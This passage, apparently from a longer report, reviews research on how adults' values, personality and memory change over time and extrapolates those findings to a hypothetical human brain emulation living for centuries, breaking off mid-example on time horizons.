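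All the participants in both analyses were born between 1965 and 1978, so they grew older while Germany changed. If the financial crisis of 2008 made Germans of every age more cautious, that change would look like an effect of age in these data. Following people for years separates change within them from differences between generations, but it can't by itself separate the effects of ageing from those of events that affect everyone.

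*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 people who were between 16 and 84 in 2008 and who answered all seven surveys over the next 12 years. The youngest generation, aged 21 on average at the start, changed most, coming to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. The oldest hardly changed. Hedonism mattered more to younger generations, but its average importance didn't change within any generation over the 12 years. Researchers with only one survey could easily have concluded that people lose interest in pleasure as they age.

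Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.61, with 0.48 for the youngest generation and 0.64 for people born between 1946 and 1964. A quarter of participants had correlations below about 0.47 and another quarter above 0.84, so some people kept almost exactly the same priorities while others rearranged many of theirs.

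### Where the panels disagree

Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used 11 years of data from the same Dutch panel but kept people who had missed surveys, which gave them 10,860 participants aged 25 to 70. They also found that young adults changed fastest and that stimulation and achievement became less important to them. But they found that universalism rose at every age, and that benevolence and conformity rose among younger adults and fell among older ones. The fall in conformity doesn't fit the common belief that people keep becoming more conventional as they age.

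In the two Dutch analyses, Leijen and colleagues attribute the differences between old and young mainly to generation, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mostly to age. Both teams used the same panel and reached opposite conclusions, so 12 years of data is probably too little to show which explanation is right. They also sorted the survey questions differently. For example, Leijen and colleagues counted freedom as part of self-direction and wisdom as part of universalism, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu did the reverse. This may be why only Leijen and colleagues found that self-direction rose.

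The New Zealand evidence is harder to interpret. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years. Older participants gave more weight to conservation and self-transcendence than younger ones did. Later papers disagree about how individuals changed. Leijen and colleagues say both groups of values rose over the three years, but Smallenbroek and Stanciu say both fell. Older people can score higher than younger people even while everyone's score is falling, for instance if the mood of the country changes.

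Self-transcendence rose in both German panels, but in the Netherlands only universalism rose at all ages. Conservation rose up to the forties in Germany, while in the Netherlands security and conformity followed different patterns. The German and Dutch researchers both found that values changed fastest in early adulthood.

### Real change and measurement error

If someone rates security 6 this year and 5 next year, her values may have changed, or she may have hesitated between the two numbers both times. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that in earlier studies the correlation between the same people's answers averaged about 0.75 when they were taken six weeks apart and 0.56 when they were taken one to two years apart. Few people can have changed their guiding principles in six weeks, so most of the gap between 0.75 and 1 must come from misreadings, passing moods and other errors.

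Suppose that nobody's values changed at all in six weeks. Then 0.75 is the questionnaire's reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Error lowers the correlation between two occasions in proportion:

observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

Corrected for measurement error, the correlation over one to two years would be 0.56 divided by 0.75, or about 0.75. The observed correlation is 0.44 below 1, and error would account for 0.25 of that gap and change for 0.19. This split is rough because the two figures come from different studies. People may also remember their earlier answers after six weeks, which would make the questionnaire seem more reliable than it is.

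The 12-year Dutch panel also suggests that a large share of the measured change is error. Its rank-order stability averaged 0.54 between surveys one year apart and 0.53 between those three years apart. If people had been steadily changing places, the correlation should have been much lower after three years than after one. Over the full 12 years it fell only to 0.44. Other questionnaires give higher figures. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, reports average correlations of 0.69 and then 0.77 over successive four-year gaps for 270 people in their twenties, although people of that age should be among the least stable.

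Such error makes individuals look more changeable than they are, but it does not explain the changes in averages, because random mistakes mostly cancel out in a large group. People may also look stable because they repeat a habitual description of themselves. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* provides some evidence against this, since other people's ratings of a person's values were no less stable over three years than the person's own.

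### Settled views and lasting changes

Even a real change may not last. A man who has just been burgled may care more about security for a few months and then return to his usual view. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, distinguish two accounts of how people's answers change:

active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

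settled dispositions: answer now = settled level + temporary influences

Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement as 2, and two years later as 4. If she has updated her view, 4 is the best prediction of her next answer. If she has a settled view, both answers are equally good evidence of it, and their average, 3, is a better prediction. Researchers can therefore check, across many people, whether the second answer predicts the third better than the first does.

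Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart. About 40 per cent of the questions showed no sign of active updating, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley used a different statistical method and analysed each of the survey's three panels separately. Of the resulting 536 cases, the settled account fitted better in 71 per cent and active updating in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions fitted active updating better in all three panels, and they concerned reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home.

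Under this definition, someone who answers almost at random around the same average also has a settled view. The method can't detect slow change well either, because each panel lasted only about four years. At the rate the German peace activists changed, conservation would rise by about a tenth of a point on a nine-point scale in that time. The settled account also allows the average answer to move, so the researchers could still classify people's views as settled if everyone became slightly more cautious each year. Most of the questions were about particular issues or habits, not basic values.

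Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, while studies using longer ones increasingly find that attitudes and values change after major life events. The longest study of values cited here, however, found remarkable stability. Searing, Jacoby and Tyner (2018), in *The Endurance of Politicians' Values Over Four Decades*, asked members of the British House of Commons to rank political values in 1971–73 and again about forty years later. They concluded that politicians' values take shape by their early thirties and mostly last into retirement. But politicians defend their values in public, and voters and colleagues may punish them for changing their minds, a pressure most people don't face to the same degree.

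### Predicting one's own values

People may also underestimate how much they will change. In a study published in 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change in the past than they expected in the future. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seemed to think they would stay much as they were.

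One objection is that the study compared forecasts with memories, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. If they do, the forecasts could still be accurate. Comparing the forecasts with changes measured in panel studies would avoid that problem, but measured changes include errors in people's answers, which people wouldn't think to forecast.

Another objection is that predicting no change can be sensible. Suppose a woman rates security 4 and is sure that in ten years she will rate it 3 or 5, but has no idea which. If a researcher asks her to fill in the questionnaire as she will in ten years, her best single answer is 4, which would make her seem to expect no change. Ten years later, she will know which way her rating moved and can report it. Forecasts would therefore show less change than memories even if nobody underestimated how much they would change.

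Someone deciding whether to be copied would face the same difficulty over a much longer period. Her best single guess about her values in 300 years might be that they will be the same as now, but that guess would still be very unlikely to be true. It would be more useful to ask her how far each value might move in either direction, and which of those changes she would be willing to risk.

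## Extending measured stability from decades to centuries

The longest studies of how much people stay the same track personality traits, which are lasting patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour. Psychologists usually group these traits into the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel low). These studies cover little more than sixty years at most, so any figure for 300 years depends on an assumption about how people would keep changing after that.

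### Personality after fifty years

In 1960 an American project gave a personality questionnaire to high-school students across the country. Fifty years later, researchers traced a random sample and sent the survivors a shorter version. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2018) compared the answers of 1,795 people, whose average age was 16 the first time and 67 the second. Across ten traits, the correlation between the two occasions averaged 0.23, ranging from 0.09 for impulsiveness to 0.34 for "culture", an interest in art and refinement. After correction for measurement error, the average rose to 0.31.

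If a trait follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that someone who was above average at 16 has about a 60 per cent chance of being above average at 67. With no stability, the chance would be 50 per cent.

The correction is rough because it relies on 38 other people who took the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. For the trait the questionnaire calls mature personality, which is mostly about working responsibly, one method of correction gives 0.43 and another gives 0.31, though the average across traits hardly changes. The people who took part again had also been slightly calmer and more responsible at 16 than those who didn't.

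The correlation is low partly because the participants were so young at the start. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies to estimate the correlation between trait measurements taken about seven years apart. It rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A newer analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), used 189 samples with 178,503 people and found that stability levels off in young adulthood, with little sign of a rise after 25. The traits of an emulated thirty-year-old would therefore probably be about as stable at the start as they would ever become.

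An even longer study, *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016), followed up 174 Scots after 63 years and found no significant correlation between the two sets of ratings for any of six characteristics. But teachers rated the participants at 14, while the participants or someone close to them provided the ratings at 77. Different raters may disagree about the same person, so a change of rater can lower the correlation even if nobody's personality has changed. After allowing for differences between raters, the study found significant stability in one characteristic, stability of moods.

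### Two formulas

One way to extend these results is to assume that change accumulates. Suppose that each year people keep, on average, a fraction s of their distance from the group's average, and that new influences unrelated to their past keep the group as varied as before. If s is 0.97, someone who starts 10 points above average will on average be 9.7 points above it after one year and 9.4 after two. The fraction s is also the correlation between one year and the next, and it multiplies every year:

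correlation after t years = s^t

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise separated real change from measurement error by assuming that nothing pulls people back to where they began, so their starting position eventually stops mattering. In 1984 James Conley estimated that annual stability (s) was about 0.98 for personality and 0.99 for intelligence.

Another possibility is that part of the difference between people never changes. Call its share of the variation p, and suppose that the rest changes as before and is unrelated to the permanent part. The permanent part contributes p to the correlation however long the gap, while the contribution of the changing part shrinks from 1 − p towards zero:

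correlation after t years = p + (1 − p)s^t

Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, built a fuller model with a permanent part of this kind. In this model, random events push people away from their usual level and the permanent part draws them back, as in set-point theories of happiness. People also choose surroundings that suit them, which slows change further. For instance, a sociable woman makes outgoing friends, who keep her sociable.

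With suitable numbers, the two formulas give similar results for the first twenty years.

| Years | Change accumulates (s = 0.97) | Permanent share (p = 0.55, s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 0.55 |

Most studies last ten years or less, and their questionnaires differ so much in reliability that a gap of 0.03 or 0.06 is easy to miss. Fraley and Roberts show the same problem in real data by drawing two curves through one set of adult correlations, one that falls to zero and one that levels off at about 0.55.

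The two columns are far apart by fifty years, the span of Damian and colleagues' study, which gives some support to a permanent share. Fraley and Roberts' results, from studies of thirty years or less, implied that correlations starting in adolescence would level off at about 0.20 before correction for error, and Damian and colleagues found 0.23.

But accumulating change could produce the same result if people changed quickly when young and slowly afterwards. Suppose the corrected correlation between 16 and 30 was 0.45, and s was 0.99 for the next 36 years. The correlation over the fifty years would be 0.31, as observed. Two measurements can't separate these explanations. Fraley and Roberts say researchers need at least three, and preferably many more.

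### One set of data, two answers

On the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack analysed a survey that measured American adults three times, about ten years apart. For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.78 between the first and second surveys, 0.80 between the second and third, and 0.72 between the first and third. If change accumulated and the measurements were perfect, the last figure should be 0.78 × 0.80, or 0.62. Random error would explain why it is higher, because error lowers all three correlations but enters the product twice. Heise's method uses the discrepancy to estimate reliability:

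reliability = (0.78 × 0.80) / 0.72 = 0.87

Dividing 0.72 by 0.87 gives a corrected correlation of 0.83 over twenty years. The corrected figures for the Big Five range from 0.83 for neuroticism to 0.92 for extraversion and conscientiousness.

Three hundred years is fifteen periods of twenty years. If change accumulates at the same rate, the correlation falls to 0.83^15, or about 0.06, for neuroticism and to 0.92^15, or about 0.29, for extraversion and conscientiousness. On the most stable traits, people would keep their relative position over three centuries about as well as Damian and colleagues' participants did between ages 16 and 67.

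These results are very sensitive to small errors. If the twenty-year figure for extraversion were 0.93 instead of 0.92, the 300-year figure would be 0.34 instead of 0.29. Rounding the annual figure causes a larger error. Schimmack's table gives extraversion an annual stability of 1.00, which would mean that people's rankings never changed, but the unrounded value is about 0.996. Conley also noted in a comment on the post that people had answered the same questionnaire each time, and that practice with it probably made them look more stable than they were. His own estimate of 0.98 a year would give a correlation of only 0.002 after 300 years.

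The American figures for neuroticism fit a model with a permanent share just as well. With p at 0.68 and s at 0.9, the second formula gives a correlation of 0.79 after ten years, midway between the two ten-year correlations, and 0.72 after twenty. It needs no further allowance for error, and after 300 years the correlation would still be 0.68. The same three correlations therefore fit both a model in which people would keep almost nothing of their original positions after 300 years and one in which they would keep most of them.

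### Evidence for a permanent share

Schimmack (2019), *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years*, provides a fourth measurement, from a German panel that measured the Big Five in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. In his model, which has a permanent and a changing part, the permanent share was between 0.64 and 0.74, and the changing part kept between 65 and 79 per cent of its value from one year to the next. For neuroticism the permanent share was 0.67, very close to the 0.68 that fits the American data.

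Other studies also suggest that correlations level off above zero. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, combined many studies and attributed 83 per cent of the reliable differences in personality to stable influences. Terracciano, Costa and McCrae (2006), in *Personality Plasticity After Age 30*, followed adults for up to 42 years and found the correlations declined towards a level above zero. Fraley and Roberts' model of neuroticism fitted the data worse without its permanent part, although the correlations covered only ages 1 to 30.

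Estimates differ on how quickly the changing part of personality fades. In Anusic and Schimmack's model, it fades so fast that the correlation between repeated measurements should be the same after twenty years as after ten. In the American survey, the correlation for each of the Big Five traits was lower after twenty years than after ten, so at least some changes last longer than the model allows.

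Calling part of a trait "permanent" also goes beyond what anyone has observed. In the German panel, the word means that Schimmack's model showed no change in that part over twelve years. If its annual stability were actually 0.998, it would lose about 2 per cent of its contribution to the correlation in twelve years, too little for anyone to notice, but 45 per cent in 300 years. The correlation for neuroticism would then be 0.37 instead of 0.67.

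| Assumption | Correlation after 300 years | Chance that someone above average is still above average |
|---|---|---|
| Change accumulates, at Conley's rate | 0.002 | 50% |
| Change accumulates, at the American rate for neuroticism | 0.06 | 52% |
| Change accumulates, at the American rate for extraversion | 0.29 | 59% |
| German share for neuroticism, fading by 0.2% a year | 0.37 | 62% |
| German share for neuroticism, truly permanent | 0.67 | 73% |

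The evidence favours some lasting core of personality over decades, so the top rows probably exaggerate how fast people change rank relative to one another. But the evidence can't distinguish between the last two rows. Researchers would need very precise measurements of human lives over many decades to do that, because a part of personality that faded by 0.2 per cent a year would still make about 90 per cent of its original contribution after fifty years.

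Extrapolations of stability can be far off even within one lifetime. Conley's estimate for intelligence of 0.99 a year, taken mostly from shorter studies, implies a correlation of about 0.52 over 66 years. In *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, Deary and Brett (2015) compared an intelligence test that Scottish children took at 11 with a reading test they took at 77, and found a correlation of 0.72, even without correcting for error. Participants with better scores as children were more likely to take part in old age, so they weren't typical. Still, for an ability at least, the extrapolation overestimated change.

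### What the correlations leave out

As with values, these correlations don't show changes that everyone shares. On average, Damian and colleagues' participants became much more responsible as they aged. Their average score for mature personality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 at age 16 to 0.85 at 67. On any given trait, about 40 per cent of people changed by more than measurement error would easily explain, and 98 per cent did so on at least one of the ten traits.

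Multiplying that rise by six does not give a valid estimate for 300 years, since a second rise of the same size would already go past the top of the scale. Adults may also stop changing in a common direction. Schimmack found no steady trend in the average of any Big Five trait over the twelve years of the German panel. But a shared change too slow to detect in twelve years could be large after 300.

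Stable traits also don't guarantee stable values, since a hard-working, sociable campaigner can change sides and remain just as hard-working and sociable. Extrapolation is even less certain for values than for traits. In the Dutch panel, the correlation between people's earlier and later answers was 0.54 over one year and 0.44 over twelve. If change accumulates at the rate those two figures imply, the correlation would be below 0.01 after 300 years. If it had instead levelled off by the twelfth year, and measurement error explained all of the one-year shortfall from a perfect correlation, the true correlation would stay at about 0.8 however long people lived.

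Differences in contentment are probably less permanent than differences in personality. Anusic and Schimmack attributed between 42 and 56 per cent of the reliable differences in life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood to changing influences, compared with 17 per cent for personality. An emulation of a cheerful person would therefore be less likely to still be cheerful after three centuries than an emulation of a tidy person would be to still be tidy.

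Finally, whatever holds people near their usual level might not exist for an emulation. Genes are the obvious candidate, but Fraley and Roberts point out that a constant feature of people's surroundings would produce the same pattern of correlations. Damian and colleagues suggest that some people might play the same role, such as the clown or the leader, at school and in old age. A person's body, native language and society also change little compared with their moods and jobs.

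An emulation would start with the brain that these influences had shaped, but might lose the influences themselves. If genes keep a person anxious by continually adjusting brain chemistry, an emulation that left out that process would no longer be drawn back to the original level of anxiety, and its changes might accumulate. But losing a body could also make an emulation more stable. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) found, in large Australian and German panels, that stability tended to decline in later life, and that changes in health accounted for the decline. An emulation whose model neurons never aged would avoid that source of change.

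## Biological ageing and accumulated experience as causes of change

A woman of seventy has lived forty years longer than a woman of thirty, has a body forty years older, and can expect to die much sooner. If she is also calmer and more reliable, any of these differences might be the reason. Psychologists who report that a trait changes with age are reporting the combined effect of all three:

change per year = effect of another year's experience + effect of another year's bodily ageing + effect of having a year less to live

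Over fifty years, the traits that Damian and colleagues measured shifted by half a standard deviation on average, or about 0.01 standard deviations a year. If bodily ageing caused the whole shift, an emulation held at the biological age of thirty would not change in this way. If experience caused it, the emulation would change as fast as a living person. The emulation would change twice as fast as a living person if experience added 0.02 a year and ageing took away 0.01, leaving the 0.01 seen in people.

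### Counting from death instead of birth

Researchers can separate these causes by counting the years left before death instead of the years since birth. Suppose two women are both 75, and one will die at 77 and the other at 95. If contentment depends on age, they should be about equally content now. If it depends on nearness to death, the first woman should be about as content now as the second will be at 93. In 2008 Denis Gerstorf and colleagues applied this method to members of the German panel who had since died, and found that life satisfaction in old age was more closely related to time to death than to age.

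People close to death are often ill, so differences between them and others of the same age may reflect failing bodies rather than a sense that time is short. Researchers can also estimate bodily age from measures such as lung function, and compare people of the same age whose bodies have aged at different rates. Neither method shows the effect of experience, because the people being compared have lived equally long. At most, researchers can attribute to experience the changes that bodily ageing and nearness to death don't explain.

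Emulations would allow a better test, because a researcher could run two copies of the same person, one with ageing built into the model and one without, and give them similar lives. The researcher would still have to decide which changes count as ageing. The death of a neuron clearly does, and the strengthening of a connection through piano practice clearly doesn't, but the slow loss of seldom-used connections might count as either.

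### Maturation or social roles

Up to about the age of thirty, people tend to become more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic. According to five-factor theory, biological maturation causes this, much as it causes growth in height. Social-investment theorists think that people change because they take on adult roles. A new employee who has to arrive on time every morning gets into the habit of being punctual, and the habit spreads to the rest of her life. An emulation of an unreliable twenty-year-old that never aged might stay unreliable for 300 years if five-factor theory is right, but if the social-investment theorists are right, it would probably improve once other people depended on it.

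Bleidorn, Klimstra and colleagues (2013), in *Personality maturation around the world*, compared countries where people start work and families at different ages. They first estimated how steeply each trait rises or falls with age in each country, then tried to predict that slope:

age trend in a country = average trend + a × timing of first jobs + b × timing of families + remainder

If maturation follows a genetic timetable shared by everyone, it should happen at about the same age in every country. *Personality Maturation Around the World* used online questionnaire answers from 884,328 young adults in 62 nations. Young people in every region tended to mature in the same direction, but earlier in countries where they took on adult roles earlier.

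This supports social roles as a cause, but countries where people marry and start work early also differ from others in wealth, schooling and health. The researchers did not follow the same people over time, so differences between generations may explain part of the pattern.

Twin studies approach the question from the other side. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if genes influence how people change, identical twins should change more alike. A rough estimate is:

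share of differences in change due to genes = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If changes in neuroticism correlated at 0.4 between identical twins and 0.2 between fraternal twins, genes would account for 40 per cent of the differences in change. The other 60 per cent would come from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Personality Trait Stability and Growth* (2011) reported that both genes and unshared experiences accounted for personality changes during the transition to adulthood.

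Twin studies explain why some people change more than others, not why people change on average. If everyone became calmer by the same amount on the same genetic timetable, a twin study would find no genetic influence, because there would be no differences to explain. Genes can also act through the roles people take on. A sociable temperament may lead someone to find a partner early, and living with a partner may then change her. An emulation whose genes no longer did anything could still be affected in this way, because its temperament would lead it into the same kinds of situation.

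### What life events do to personality

A more direct test of social-investment theory is to measure people before and after they take on a role. *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) combined 44 such studies, covering 121,187 participants. *Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven large panels from Australia, the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, with 196,256 participants in all. The table gives the statistically significant changes in Big Five traits that the 2023 analysis found after particular events, in standard deviations.

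| Event and trait | Bühler and colleagues | Haehner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First or new job: conscientiousness | +0.28 | +0.05 a year later |
| Marriage: openness | −0.18 | −0.05 a year later |
| Graduation: emotional stability | +0.16 | no significant change |
| New relationship: conscientiousness | +0.15 | no significant change |
| Birth of a child: extraversion | −0.10 | no significant change |
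| Divorce: conscientiousness | +0.10 | −0.09 in the year before, none after |
| Unemployment: emotional stability | +0.10 | −0.06 in the year before, none after |
| Unemployment: conscientiousness | −0.06 | no significant change |

The second column deserves more weight. Two-thirds of the studies that Bühler and colleagues combined had no comparison group, and the largest effect in the table comes from only 612 people. Many people start their first job at an age when they would be growing more conscientious anyway. Haehner and colleagues compared people with themselves at times unrelated to the event and adjusted for the usual change with age. Across all the traits and events, the significant changes averaged 0.05 standard deviations, and most had disappeared after two years.

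In the same panels, life satisfaction fell by 0.47 standard deviations in the year after the death of a spouse. The questionnaires could evidently detect a large effect on someone's life, so the small numbers are not simply a failure to detect change. However, the questionnaires were short and might miss subtle changes in personality.

These effects are too small to explain how much people change over a lifetime. Ten events would each have to shift a trait permanently by 0.05 standard deviations in the same direction to produce a change of half a standard deviation. *Using Within-Person Change in Three Large Panel Studies*, which followed the same people as they aged, found trends in the Big Five that were generally moderate to large. Smaller studies of young people also suggest that the roles have little effect. *Personality Development in Emerging Adulthood* found that neither leaving home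 nor finishing school affected changes in the Big Five. *Personality Development from Age 12 to 25* found very few links between personality and such transitions, and in some of those personality predicted the transition, with more extraverted people starting their first job earlier.

This weakens the theory that entering a role changes people, but it doesn't show that biological ageing causes the change. A role might change people gradually, over thousands of ordinary days, rather than at the wedding or on the first day at work. People may also respond to the same event in opposite ways, and an average can hide this, as it can with happiness after bereavement. Haehner and colleagues note that many people believe a life event has changed their personality, and some of them may be right.

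Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, looked for such differences in 623 people over four years, using self-ratings and ratings by friends and relatives. The effects varied with age, gender, how people saw the event, how long ago it had happened and who did the rating. They also tabulate effects from four earlier reviews, including the two above, and no effect appeared in all four.

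The effect of repeated events is also unclear, and it matters more in a life long enough for a dozen careers. Oeltjen and Kandler cite initial evidence that repeated events have a cumulative effect on personality, but also a study in which some events affected life satisfaction less when they happened again. Someone starting a tenth job, for example, might learn nothing new about being punctual.

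### Slower thinking and fuller memories

Older people take longer to recall a name or learn a list of words, and most researchers have blamed the ageing brain. *Recognition memory across the lifespan* describes Timothy Salthouse's influential account, in which mental operations speed up until young adulthood and slow down from the twenties onwards. In this account, slowness causes other failures. A listener who needs all her time to make out the words has none left to consider what they imply. If she is slow enough, she may have forgotten the start of an argument by the time she reaches the end, so she can't compare the two.

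In 2014 Michael Ramscar and colleagues proposed that older people's performance reflects how much they know. In their simulations, computer models that had learned more performed more like older adults, although nothing in the models had deteriorated. A retired teacher who has known forty Emmas, for example, has more memories to sort through than a pupil who has known two. If accumulated knowledge is the main cause of slowing with age, an emulation would also slow down as it learned, even if its neurons stayed young.

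Neither biological ageing nor accumulated experience fully explains how cognitive performance changes with age. In *Cognitive performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations*, which covers Finns aged 7 to 92, learning and memory peaked before the age of twenty, while reaction time stayed fairly stable and declined only mildly in old age. If general slowing were the main cause, reaction time should have declined more. But learning and memory fell more steeply in old age, which is hard to attribute to accumulated experience. Someone who learns at a steady rate doubles her experience between twenty and forty but adds less than a third between seventy and ninety. Unless searching a memory gets harder much faster than its contents grow, the decline should not speed up. Biological ageing probably contributes by then, although the generations also differed in schooling,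 which may explain part of the decline.

Other skills last longer. *Age and cognitive skills* used repeated tests of the same adults to separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. It found that literacy and numeracy declined only at later ages, and that decline was not inevitable among people who used these skills. That is encouraging for someone who expects to work for centuries, although people may stop using a skill because they are already losing it.

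### How full a memory would get

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used several methods to estimate how much an adult remembers and arrived at about a billion bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a person accumulates those bits over seventy years, they gain about 14 million a year. At that rate, an emulation copied at thirty would hold about 4.7 billion bits after another 300 years, which would fit on a compact disc.

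Landauer estimated how much information people can use, not how much of the brain is needed to store it. A human brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses, or about 21,000 for each of the 4.7 billion bits, so the emulation would run out of room within 300 years only if each usable bit took up more than that. At 1,000 synapses a bit, there would be room for about 7,000 years. Nobody knows the true figure. Landauer also speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because they have far more storage than they need. If so, a long life might do harm well before the memory was full.

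Finding a memory is the more immediate difficulty. After 300 years, the emulation would have eleven times as many memories as it had at thirty. Searching them one at a time would take eleven times as long, but if each clue halved the possibilities, the emulation would need only three or four more clues. Brains probably search in a way closer to the second method, since a man of sixty doesn't take twice as long as a man of thirty to recall his own address.

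Most trouble with recall comes from similar memories obstructing one another, which psychologists call interference. Old memories can obstruct new ones, and vice versa. Someone who has parked in the same car park 5,000 times may forget where the car is today but easily recall her wedding. Three centuries of sorting mail would therefore produce far more interference than three centuries of varied work, even if both lives filled the memory equally.

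### What forgetting would change

Forgetting would limit the number of stored memories and the interference between them. If a person lost 1 per cent of her memories every year, regardless of their age, her store would level off at about a hundred years' worth. After 300 years, she would have about 5 per cent of the memories she had when she was copied. Real forgetting is less even, because people rehearse some memories and those that survive the first few years tend to last.

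Philosophers have suggested that forgetting could make old pleasures new again, but this depends on what is forgotten. A chess player may forget every game she has played and still see at once how a beginner's attack will fail. On the theory behind Yu and colleagues' program, people tire of what they can predict, so she would still find the game dull. To enjoy it as she did at first, she would have to lose her skill as well. Someone who forgot in the usual human way, keeping the general pattern but losing the particular occasions, might still be bored and be unable to say why.

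It is hard to predict how forgetting would affect a person's values. A man might give money to a hospice because he remembers how its nurses treated his dying mother. Two hundred years later, he may have forgotten the nurses and most of what he knew about his mother. He might stop giving, or he might continue out of a conviction he can no longer explain. If he continued, a questionnaire would show no change in his values, although he would have lost what once made the hospice matter to him. He would also find it harder to tell whether his reason still applied, for instance if the hospice had become badly run.

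### Whether experienced minds become inflexible

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of emulations and argues that their minds would become less flexible with experience even if their hardware never aged. In his scenario, older emulations can retire and run at slower speeds. Lemire (2015) restates the idea as a law that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. Programmers can modify a large program only so many times before it is easier to start again, and people also seem to become less adaptable with age.

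*Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes Hanson's habit of taking a surprisingly general finding and pursuing every corollary. This method works only if the finding would still hold in the new setting. The comparison with older people is weak evidence on the disputed question of whether experience alone makes people inflexible, because everyone who has grown inflexible with experience has also had an ageing brain.

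The comparison with software avoids that problem but has others. Programs decay partly because programmers add features in a hurry, leave, and are replaced by people who don't understand the original design. A brain has no such turnover, and it adjusts its own connections as it learns. Programmers can also reorganise an old program if someone funds the work. Lemire states the law without exceptions, which is much more than these examples could establish. It is more plausible that complex systems tend to become rigid unless something counteracts this.

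A better argument for Hanson's conclusion is that each new year adds a smaller share to a person's total experience. Suppose someone judges how trustworthy people are by averaging everything she has seen, with every year counting equally. At thirty, one more year makes up about 3 per cent of the evidence. At 330 it makes up 0.3 per cent, so the same betrayal would change her opinion only about a tenth as much. This would happen even if her brain were perfectly healthy. It is sensible if people are as trustworthy as they ever were, but if they have changed, she will be very slow to notice.

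The same arithmetic could help explain why Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that values changed less in older adults than in younger ones, though older people also tend to have more settled jobs and families. Forgetting would limit the effect. If each year's evidence lost 1 per cent of its weight annually, the latest year would always count for at least 1 per cent of the total, however long she lived. An emulation that forgot nothing might therefore become more rigid than one with an ordinary human memory.

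*Prediction in the Aging Brain* offers three explanations of why people in later life rely more on stored knowledge and less on new learning. Some abilities may wear out sooner than others. The shift may be useful because learning takes resources and a knowledgeable person gains less from it. Or it may be useful because old people who keep their knowledge can pass it on to the young. If abilities wear out, an emulation with young neurons should keep learning. If people learn less because they already know a great deal, an emulation's learning might also slow as its knowledge grows. But evolution could instead have tied the shift to bodily age, which was a good guide to how much our ancestors knew. In that case, the shift would not occur in an emulation whose body stayed thirty.

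An employer could avoid the problem by returning to a saved copy of the emulation at thirty, though this would not help the old one. Comparing the two could also show what kind of inflexibility the old one had. Both could learn an invented alphabet, which would conflict with little that either knew, and then a keyboard with the letters rearranged, which would conflict with the old one's 300 years of typing. If the old emulation fell behind only on the keyboard, its habits would be interfering. If it was also much slower with the alphabet, its ability to learn would have declined even though it had not aged biologically.

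## How the time people expect to have left changes their goals

A person's time horizon is how much time they believe remains in their life or in a phase of it. Researchers can study its effects separately from those of age by asking people to imagine that they have more or less time left. The psychologist Laura Carstensen has argued since the early 1990s that time horizons explain many of the differences between young and old people's goals. If she is right, an emulation that expected to live for centuries might go on choosing goals as a young person does, however old it became.

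### Socioemotional selectivity theory

Carstensen's theory, which she and two colleagues set out in *Taking time seriously* (1999), divides social goals into knowledge goals and emotional goals. Knowledge goals, such as getting to know people in a new profession, usually bring benefits later, while emotional goals, such as spending an evening with a sister, bring them at once. People give priority to knowledge when they see their future as open-ended and to emotion when they see it as limited. *The Theory Behind the Age-Related Positivity Effect* (Reed and Carstensen, 2012) adds that adults of every age have both kinds of goal, and that only their relative importance changes.

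Some invented numbers show why a horizon might have this effect. Suppose that an evening with an old friend is worth 10 to a woman. An evening with a stranger is worth only 4, but it brings another 0.5 in every later year, because the stranger may become a friend or teach her something useful. If she has T years left,

value of meeting the stranger = 4 + 0.5T

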